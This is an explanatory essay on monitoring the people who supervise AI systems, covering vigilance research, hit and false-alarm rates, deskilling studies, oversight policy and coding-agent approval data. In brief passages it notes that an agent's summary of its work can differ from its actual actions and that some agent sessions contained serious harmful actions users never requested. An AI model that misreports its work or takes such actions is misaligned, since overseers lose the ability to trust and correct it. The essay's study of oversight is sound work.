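# Monitoring the People Who Operate AI Systems: Performance Logs, Video and Their Limits

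## What operators of AI systems do and how their attention fails

An operator is someone who supervises, approves or can override an AI or other automated system while it runs. Operator monitoring is the collection of data on that person's attention or decisions, not on the system itself. The European Union's AI Act requires an operator for high-risk uses of AI, and many companies and hospitals rely on one without being required to. Operators' work varies greatly from job to job, and so do the ways their supervision fails.

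The driver of a car that steers, brakes and keeps its distance by itself must watch the road and take over if the car gets something wrong, but for long stretches the driver doesn't need to step in. A clinician in an emergency department is busier, reading head scans on which software has already highlighted suspect regions and printed a probability of bleeding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to work through a general framework for human oversight, and lists missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary treatment among the risks. A baggage screener checks X-ray images for weapons, which are almost never there, with or without software that marks suspicious shapes. The newest of these four jobs is that of a software developer overseeing an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks of many steps. The agent stops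 for permission before it runs certain commands, and the developer approves or refuses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this developer is both user and overseer, and wants the task finished.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a summary by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that distinguishes approving an AI system's output ("in the loop") from watching the system with the power to intervene ("on the loop"), and both from examining an output later, once somebody contests it. The first two differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. An agent that needs approval waits, so even an inattentive developer has to click, which leaves a record. A driver who stops watching leaves no such record, and the car keeps going. A log of decisions therefore contains something about the developer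 but very little about the driver, which is the basic argument for pointing a camera at the driver. Later review allows more time and lets a second person check the output, but the harm may already have happened, and reviewers often see only a sample. One person can also do more than one of these jobs. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading on the spot and also reports the pattern to colleagues who follow the system over weeks.

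### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he copied the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank white face in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

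Detection fell steeply early in the watch and stayed low, but the break restored performance completely. (Shalev places the drop after the first 30 minutes, while Hemmerich and colleagues place it within them.) Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in detecting rare events as a watch goes on.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in attention. One group watched the clock while expecting a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but the message then made them sharply better. Another group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and being briefed to be on high alert at that point made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class the telephone call, like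 the rest break, as an interruption. They report that feedback on performance also helped, but urging people to be attentive did not. If they are right, the call may have worked mostly by interrupting the task. Employers should probably expect little from reminding operators how much depends on them, and more from giving them breaks and telling them what they missed.

The half-hour before attention declines is not fixed. Shalev notes that researchers can now produce a decline within minutes by making the task harder. A screener at a real checkpoint also works around colleagues, passengers and noise, which Mackworth's participants did not.

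A falling hit rate (the share of faults that the operator catches) can have more than one cause. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates two of them. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a fault from a sound item. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. In the usual form of the theory

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

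where the false alarm rate is the share of sound items wrongly flagged and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Suppose that a screener starts a shift by catching 90% of threats and flagging 10% of harmless bags. That gives a d′ of about 2.6. Two hours later the screener catches 70%. If false alarms have dropped to 2%, d′ is still about 2.6: the screener can tell the bags apart as well as before and has become reluctant to call. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has fallen to about 1.8, and the screener really has become worse at the job.

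Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, which is that during part of the watch the operator may not be looking, because of sleep, a glance elsewhere or a daydream. The operator then makes neither hits nor false alarms, and in the totals this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about how much lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention each contribute to the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. More recent work points towards the criterion and lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which only those two robustly predicted the decrement. If that holds outside the laboratory, many operators who miss a fault late in a shift could still have seen it. It also means that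 the hit rate alone is a poor guide to why operators miss faults. Diagnosis also requires a count of false alarms, and knowing where the operator was looking helps to identify lapses.

### Complacency, automation bias and fatigue

Mackworth's participants worked without automation. Operators who have it can fail by trusting it too much, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. They say this overreliance can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

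Complacency is the monitoring failure in which an operator stops checking a system because it has been working. Research doesn't fully support the word's suggestion of laziness. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, traces complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A clinician with many patients waiting may skim the scans that software has passed because attention seems to be needed elsewhere, and most of the time this is sensible.

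Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias and complacency to different machine errors, which they study at the first failure after a run of correct performance. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, as when the software highlights a harmless region on the head scan and the clinician starts treating a bleed that does not exist. Missing advice exposes complacency, as when the software leaves a real bleed unmarked and the clinician moves on to the next patient. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

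Developers have nearly the opposite problem from radar operators, because their prompts come too often. Users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also cite a study in which experienced developers used shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they usually work. Their article, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is a position paper that relies partly on developers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that approval fatigue exists than of how common it is.

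Speed can be a good or a bad sign, depending on what is timed. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which observers of a Mackworth clock also had to respond to flashes of light. The observers detected the most signals and made the fewest false reports when they responded to the flashes fastest. Mitchell and colleagues, however, treat a shrinking review time as a warning sign. They can both be right, because the experiment timed reactions to a signal, while review time is the time spent reading before a decision. A log that records both as "response time" will mislead its readers.

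### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which are essentially to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over needs skills that the operator no longer practises, and a rest break does not restore them.

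She notes that an experienced plant operator makes few control actions and brings the process smoothly to its new level, while a novice sends it swinging back and forth around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like the novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build that knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to learn this, but somebody who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average, but lack of practice has left them less skilled.

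Bainbridge thought that operators could not be relied on even to just watch a system and call an expert if something looks wrong. Mackworth's results rule out effective watching for rare events beyond about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The old remedy was to make operators write down readings at intervals, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." (The same doubt applies to any record that an operator can complete by habit, including a click on "approve".) A deeper difficulty, Bainbridge thought, is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

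She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. And she warned against keeping operators alert by artificially increasing the rate of computer failure, because they would stop trusting the system. Anyone who plants errors in live work has to answer that objection.

Her paper relies mostly on reasoning about how skill and memory work and contains few measurements. It also concerns people who had once run the plant by hand, and she worried that later generations would lack that skill. Her worry applies to AI as well. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the knowledge they need to catch its mistakes.

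### Inability, inattention and bad intent

When a fault gets through, the operator may have been unable to stop it, may not have been paying attention, or may have let it through on purpose. An employer needs to know which, because each case needs a different remedy.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a useful test from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise the risk, be in control of their own conduct (neither exhausted nor drunk, for instance) and be motivated to do the job properly. Inability is a failure of the first or second condition, and inattention is mostly a failure of the third. The fourth can fail because of bad intent, but also because the operator is bored or the employer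 pays by volume.

The three should produce different patterns of misses. An operator who lacks the knowledge or the tools will tend to miss particular kinds of fault, as often at the start of a shift as at the end, and perhaps even after long study. Training or a better display helps, but rest does not. Misses from inattention should occur across all kinds of fault, increase with time on watch and decrease after rest. A dishonest operator is harder to find because the misses are selective, and performance on everything else may be excellent, including on planted errors (known faults inserted as a test). The evidence of dishonesty is a pattern in who gains from the misses, which a record of attention does not include.

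Real records will be harder to interpret. A tired operator may miss the hardest faults first, which looks like a lack of ability. Short review times do not prove inattention either, since the schedule may force operators to hurry. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

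### Why an accuracy dashboard can stay flat

A hypothetical example shows why data on the AI system cannot replace data on its operator. An AI agent proposes 1,000 commands a week, of which 20 are faulty. In the first week, the developer reads each command and blocks 16 of the faulty ones. By the twelfth week, the developer approves commands after a glance and blocks only one. The company's dashboard shows the share of proposed commands that were sound, which is 98% in both weeks, even though the number of faulty commands that run has risen from 4 to 19.

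The approval rate, the share of proposals that the developer accepts, hardly changes either. It rises from 98.4% to 99.9%, which a manager could mistake for a small improvement in the agent. If the company has no independent check and counts every approved command as correct, its dashboard will show accuracy rising as supervision collapses. Mitchell and colleagues worry that AI developers could then train their systems on such approvals, rewarding whatever gets past a tired reviewer.

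To see the change between the two weeks, the company would need data on the developer. There are four main ways to collect data on an operator.

| Form of monitoring | What it records | When it is read |
|---|---|---|
| Performance log | What the system proposed, what the operator saw and did, and how long it took, with time stamps | Usually afterwards, over many decisions; software can also check it during a shift |
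| Planted errors | Whether the operator catches a known fault inserted into the work | At once, if the operator gets feedback; otherwise pooled over many tests |
| Attention-tracking camera (in a vehicle, part of a driver monitoring system) | Estimates of where the operator is looking and whether the eyes are open | Within seconds, by software that warns the operator |
| Recorded video | Footage of the operator, often together with the scene or screen | Afterwards, by a person, following an incident or in sampled checks |

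## Why test operators continuously

In the example above, the developer let more and more faulty commands through while the agent's own record stayed the same. A short formula covers the general case. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the operator's hit rate, and f the share of correct outputs that the operator spoils, for instance by blocking a sound command or overruling a correct diagnosis. The final result is wrong either because the AI made an error and the operator missed it, or because the AI was right and the operator spoiled its work:

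final error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose that the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the operator spoils one correct output in a thousand. If the operator catches 80% of the AI's errors, missed errors make up 0.2% of all outputs and spoiled ones about 0.1%, for a final error rate of about 0.3%. If the operator catches only 20%, missed errors rise to 0.8% and the final error rate triples to about 0.9%, although the AI has not changed. That is about 6,000 more mistakes per million decisions. With an operator who still caught 80%, the AI's error rate would have to rise from 1% to about 4% to cause as many mistakes. A company that tests only its AI would probably notice that rise, but not the decline in the operator's performance.

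### When an operator helps at all

An operator is useful only if the final error is lower than e, the error of the AI alone. Subtracting one from the other gives

e − [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f] = e·h − (1 − e)·f,

so the operator helps if and only if e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f. The first product is the errors that the operator removes and the second is the errors that the operator adds. In the example, even the operator who catches only 20% removes 0.2% and adds 0.1%, and is still better than nobody. The break-even hit rate is about 10%.

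That threshold rises as the AI improves. Suppose a new version is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The operator who catches 80% of errors now removes errors in 0.08% of cases and adds them in 0.1%, so the AI would do slightly better alone, even though the operator is no worse at the job than before.

The formula gives every mistake equal weight, which is often wrong. At a checkpoint, a needless bag search takes a few minutes, while a missed bomb may kill people. If a missed fault does k times as much harm as a spoiled output, the condition becomes k·e·h > (1 − e)·f. With the improved AI, the operator is worth keeping if a miss does only about a quarter more harm than a spoiled output. The formula also assumes that operators correct the errors they catch, and it uses a single h for all errors, although an operator may catch 80% of errors overall and none of the most dangerous kind.

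The hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f are not independent, since both fall when an operator becomes reluctant to object. If an employer measures only the hit rate, an operator who objects to everything will get a perfect score.

The formula also shows roughly where monitoring is worthwhile. When the hit rate falls, the final error rate rises by the size of the fall multiplied by e, the AI's error rate. If e is 0.01%, the same fall from 80% to 20% adds 60 mistakes per million decisions, compared with 6,000 if e is 1%. If those 60 mistakes are easy to fix, preventing them doesn't justify putting a camera on the operator.

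### Why passing a test once is not enough

Measuring h and f once, when a company certifies an operator, is not enough because they can change. Attention can fall within half an hour, and operators can start approving by habit over weeks. It is harder to establish whether skill also fades in people who were already good at the work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

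In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in roughly the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

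Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The rate fell at all four centres. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance.

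The study compares two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (with and without AI), against 795 in the first. So the patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and the doctors may have been more hurried. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to separate haste from lost skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also objects that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. She notes that the doctors' detection rate was low to begin with, compared with a target of 35% in the United States.

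There are two other reasons for caution. The rate of advanced adenomas did not change, and the detection rate doesn't measure what share of the adenomas doctors found, because nobody knows how many they could have found.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A prospective trial in Norway has since found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before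 AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's change from the first phase to the last was statistically significant.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning may have hidden some decline. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

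Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians no longer had AI at all by the final measurement. The effect may therefore fade once the AI is gone. If so, it looks more like reduced effort or attention than lost skill. An employer still has reason to worry, because operators who use AI every week are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

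Averages also hide changes in individual doctors, which are hard to measure. Of the six experienced doctors in Norway, three got worse and three got better. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, but a drop of that size could be chance, even with more than 200 examinations in each phase. An annual review of a small sample of someone's ordinary cases will therefore miss all but the largest changes. One reason to collect data continuously is to have enough to detect smaller ones.

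### How pilots and reactor operators requalify

Pilots and nuclear plant operators must keep passing tests after they are licensed. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check at least once a year, usually in a simulator, and must take either another check or a simulator training session within six months of it. Once a year, a check pilot also observes the captain on an ordinary route. To fly passengers, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

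The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators for six years, but they must keep requalifying throughout. Each requalification cycle lasts at most two years and includes a written examination, and operators take an operating test every year. They must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the control room each quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete at least 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

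Both systems require regular practice and test people on emergencies they may never meet at work. Few people who supervise AI have anything comparable, although some professions are starting to ask for it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers both acquiring and maintaining competence with AI. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* proposes that people whose work AI has partly taken over should regularly do that work without AI, as pilots fly without the autopilot. It also proposes that oversight rules require reviewers to show they can override the system, whereas now a reviewer's presence may be enough.

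These checks are only a partial precedent for continuous monitoring. Pilots know when a simulator session is coming and can prepare for it, so it measures what they can do at their best and provides little evidence of whether they watch the instruments halfway through an uneventful night flight. The same article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automation had missed or followed its faulty prompts, with error rates of around 55% even when they had the information needed to catch the error. A yearly test can detect skill that fades over months or years, but attention changes within a shift, so measuring it requires data from ordinary shifts.

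### Oversight requirements without evidence

In most jobs that involve AI, nobody has ever checked whether the operator's supervision works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that, on the available evidence, people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify the use, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

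Green's remedy is a decision made before deployment and does not include continuous monitoring. But an agency cannot supply the evidence he requires without measuring h and f in some form, and if these change over time, evidence gathered before deployment will go out of date.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to asking for ongoing measurement. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for regular external audits of the operators as well as the system, and for standard metrics of how well oversight performs. It also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated anomalies during the work that test whether the operator is following what the system is doing.

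One of its examples shows why a better metric is needed. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If officers never overrule a correct assessment, the 5% they do overrule equals e·h, the system's error rate times the share of its errors that officers catch. A system that is wrong 5% of the time with officers who catch every error would produce that figure, but so would a system that is wrong 25% of the time with officers who catch one error in five. The figure therefore can't support more than the EDPS's claim that it raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement is.

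The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Someone who overrules good and bad advice equally often has h = f in the formula, so the condition for being useful reduces to e > 1 − e. This person improves the results only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. The experiment tested one kind of error, and the same people might well catch others.

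Green and the EDPS argue that oversight may not work. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that people get worse at oversight by doing it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They extend Bainbridge's point about unused skills to critical thinking. People who use an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt a conclusion, so they become less able to judge the agent's work, more inclined to accept it and more willing to delegate.

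The argument is weakest in its evidence that supervising agents in particular causes lasting damage. Much of the research the paper cites concerns other uses of automation, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The thesis is plausible, but so far it is partly an extrapolation. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It answers that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives some evidence against lasting damage, since doctors there showed no clear loss of skill after the AI was removed, but they were doing examinations themselves throughout. A developer who only approves an agent's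 commands gets much less practice.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right, operators may be poor judges of their own decline, because noticing it takes the same critical thinking that has weakened. The researchers value breaks, rotation and planted errors partly because these don't rely on the operator's judgement at the time. They also propose tracking behavioural signs such as falling review times, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

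### The moral crumple zone

Some critics think that companies that measure operators are looking for the fault in the wrong place. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens to operators after an accident with an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, although the operator may have had little control over what happened. Like Bainbridge, she doubts that people can take over well in an emergency. In their view, a system that relies on people to do so is badly designed. Monitoring could make matters worse by giving the company evidence against its least powerful employee.

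Cases in the EDPS paper support this concern. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to overrule it, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to object, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, staff were supposed to review the debt notices that the automated system Robodebt sent to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded them for the number of notices issued. A log of either group's work would have contained fast approvals and few objections, which a manager could have presented as proof of negligence even though the managers' own instructions had produced the behaviour.

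The same log could also have shown that they were not to blame. If one adviser in twenty misses errors that the other nineteen catch, the cause is probably something about that adviser. But if all twenty catch a smaller share of errors in the month after a new quota, the quota is the more likely cause, which would be hard to show without measurements from before the change. The EDPS gives the example of a controller who overlooks a critical alert, and wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than the controller could manage. To answer that, they need to know how many alerts there were and what the controller was doing about the others. Without any record, the controller is still likely to be blamed, because their name is on the shift.

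This reply depends on what the employer records and how it uses the records. If a log contains review times but leaves out the queue length, the time allowed and the manager's instructions, most failures will look like the operator's fault. Elish's argument is therefore a good reason to record working conditions along with the operator's performance, and to treat a low hit rate as the start of an investigation. It is a weaker reason not to measure, because bad design also affects the final result through h and f. For example, an interface that makes errors hard to see lowers the hit rate of everybody who uses it.

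### Replacing the operator instead

An engineer may consider continuous testing a waste of effort. If the human check catches one error in five, they may prefer to replace it with an automated check that doesn't get tired. Anthropic already offers an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, that lets users skip permission prompts.

Replacement is sometimes right. By the condition derived above, the operator does harm and should stop checking when e·h is smaller than (1 − e)·f and missed faults are no worse than spoiled outputs. But a company can find this out only by measuring the operator, and it may find that a bad check is still better than none. In the first example, removing the operator who catches 20% would raise the final error from 0.9% to 1%.

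An automated checker's hit rate and false alarm rate also need measuring, and both can change whenever somebody updates the AI it checks. If the checker is built on a similar model, it may tend to miss the errors that the AI tends to make, in which case a high hit rate on test cases would overstate how many of the AI's actual errors it catches.

Many companies will want to keep the operator and put the automated checker in front. Suppose the checker removes 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly stops nothing. The error rate of what reaches the operator then falls from 1% to 0.3%, and the hit rate at which the operator breaks even rises from about 10% to about 33%. People also watch worst when faults are rare, as they now are. An operator who was clearly worth having before the checker was added may not be afterwards, and an earlier test can't show whether they still are.

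A stronger form of the objection is also possible, that AI will soon be reliable enough to need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce systems that reliable, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

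Finally, the company can remove the AI and leave the person to do the work. Green's standard of evidence would keep a system out of use if it needed better supervision than any person can provide, whereas the engineer assumes that the human is the part to replace. The EDPS would also reject outright any tools that it considers flawed in themselves, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

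## Performance logs and what they can show

An employer who wants to know an operator's hit rate and false alarm rate will probably start with a performance log, because part of one usually exists already. A coding agent that stops for permission can save each answer the operator gives, and hospital software can save each warning that a doctor dismisses. How much the employer can learn from these records depends on which fields they contain and whether anybody found out which decisions were right.

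### What a useful log contains

A useful log has at least five fields for every decision.

| Field | For a developer who approves an agent's commands | What it helps an employer work out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The exact command and what it affects | What the developer agreed to |
| Information displayed | The text on the screen, and anything the developer opened before answering | Whether the developer could have seen the problem |
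| Decision | Approval, refusal or edit, or a standing rule that made a prompt unnecessary | The approval rate, and how much nobody reviewed |
| Time taken | When the prompt appeared and when the developer answered | Whether there was time to read it |
| Later outcome | Any harm that followed, or the verdict of an independent check | The hit rate and false alarm rate |

The same record should include working conditions, such as the length of the queue. It should also contain the command the agent proposed, not just the agent's description of it. An agent's account of its work can differ from what it did, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking its summaries against the raw record of its actions.

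It can be hard to tell from a performance log what the operator saw. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes of Ford cars in early 2024. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. In the second crash, in Philadelphia, one of the car's computers recorded that the system requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second before impact, but not whether the warning appeared. A warning that late would have been useless, but in a hospital the same gap could leave investigators unable to tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never got one.

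A log also has to show why a system or operator did nothing. The airbag computer in each Ford had one entry for whether automatic emergency braking was enabled and another for whether the car had requested it. The NTSB notes that with both entries, an investigator can tell whether the driver had turned the system off or the system had detected no hazard. Similarly, "no objection" in an operator's log could mean that the operator agreed, that the prompt expired or that there was no prompt.

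Mitchell and colleagues also propose that operators record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, mainly to prevent anchoring. If the log includes this first view, the final decision and the outcome, an employer can count how often the AI changed the operator's mind and how often the change was for the worse. Recording a first view takes time, so it suits a radiologist better than a developer who answers a hundred prompts a day.

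The simplest way to keep the system's record and the operator's record aligned is to take the time for both from the same clock. The records often come from different machines, and if their clocks differ by two seconds, a three-second review can look like one second or five. An approval can even appear to come after the command it authorised. The police report on the Philadelphia crash gave the time as 3:20 a.m., while the car's data put it at 3:16. Investigators worked out that the car had alerted its driver to look at the road 26 seconds before impact, but they had to match data the car had sent to Ford with the time stamps of an onboard computer to do so.

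### What an approval rate leaves out

The approval rate is the easiest figure to calculate from a log. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are dangerous.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts rejected (of 10) | 8 | 1 |
| Safe prompts rejected (of 990) | 22 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 2.2% | 2.9% |
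| Dangerous commands that run | 2 | 9 |

A manager who sees only the 97% can't tell the operator who stops most dangerous commands from the one who stops almost none. Operator B does little better than chance. Someone who rejected 30 prompts at random would catch at least one of the ten dangerous ones about a quarter of the time. A's sensitivity (d′) is about 2.9 and B's is about 0.6.

The approval rate hides the difference because dangerous prompts are rare. With e as the share of prompts that are dangerous, and h and f as before,

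rejection rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f.

If e, the share of commands that are unsafe, is 1%, an operator who goes from catching none of them to catching all of them raises the rejection rate by one percentage point. The rest of the rejection rate depends on how often the operator rejects safe commands. Collecting more prompts does not help, because only the overall rejection rate is known, while e and the separate rejection rates for unsafe and safe commands are all unknown.

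Both operators block more safe commands than dangerous ones, so if every mistake counted equally, the agent would do better without either. By the condition derived earlier, A is worth having if a dangerous command does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a needless block, and B is worth having if it does more than 29 times as much. A needless block often means only a retry, so A easily meets this condition, and even B may be worth having if the dangerous commands could wipe out a company's database.

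### Approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic published the figure in August to explain why an automated check should replace most of those prompts, but it does not explain how it counted. The company suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. That may well be right, but the figure would be the same if all the users were like operator A.

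Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in the year, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. The rise to 97% could be due to users becoming less careful, a better agent, a different mix of users or a change in what triggers a prompt.

Users object to plans much more often than to single commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they clearly don't accept whatever appears on the screen. But the difference in rejection rates doesn't show that they read plans carefully and commands carelessly. A user may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different design, and plans probably have something wrong with them far more often than single commands do. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsuitable, a perfectly attentive user would reject them at exactly these rates.

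The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear from the post whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. In addition, 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

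A log of prompts omits actions that a standing rule approves automatically. Someone who answers every prompt with care but has a standing rule that allows Python commands may be reviewing only a small part of what the agent does. The log should list all of the agent's actions and the rule, if any, that allowed each one, so that the employer can calculate what share a person reviewed.

The approval prompts people still see are also becoming less typical. Anthropic set 14 August as the date when new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier (a second AI model) decides whether each command is safe to run. Manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People will then see prompts mostly in sessions where the classifier has already blocked several actions, so their approval rate in those sessions won't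 be comparable with the 97%.

### Finding out which decisions were right

To calculate h and f, somebody has to fill in the outcome, the last field of the log. Some harm is obvious, as when a database disappears, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months.

Anthropic looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. (Serious meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 stands for something like deleting rows from a production database.)

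This is better evidence than an approval rate because it concerns what happened after people approved. But it leaves out the dangerous commands that users stopped, so it does not provide a hit rate. It also covers only sessions that the company's software had already flagged as suspicious. Users of auto mode may have been doing different work from those who approved by hand, and Anthropic does not report how often the grading model was right.

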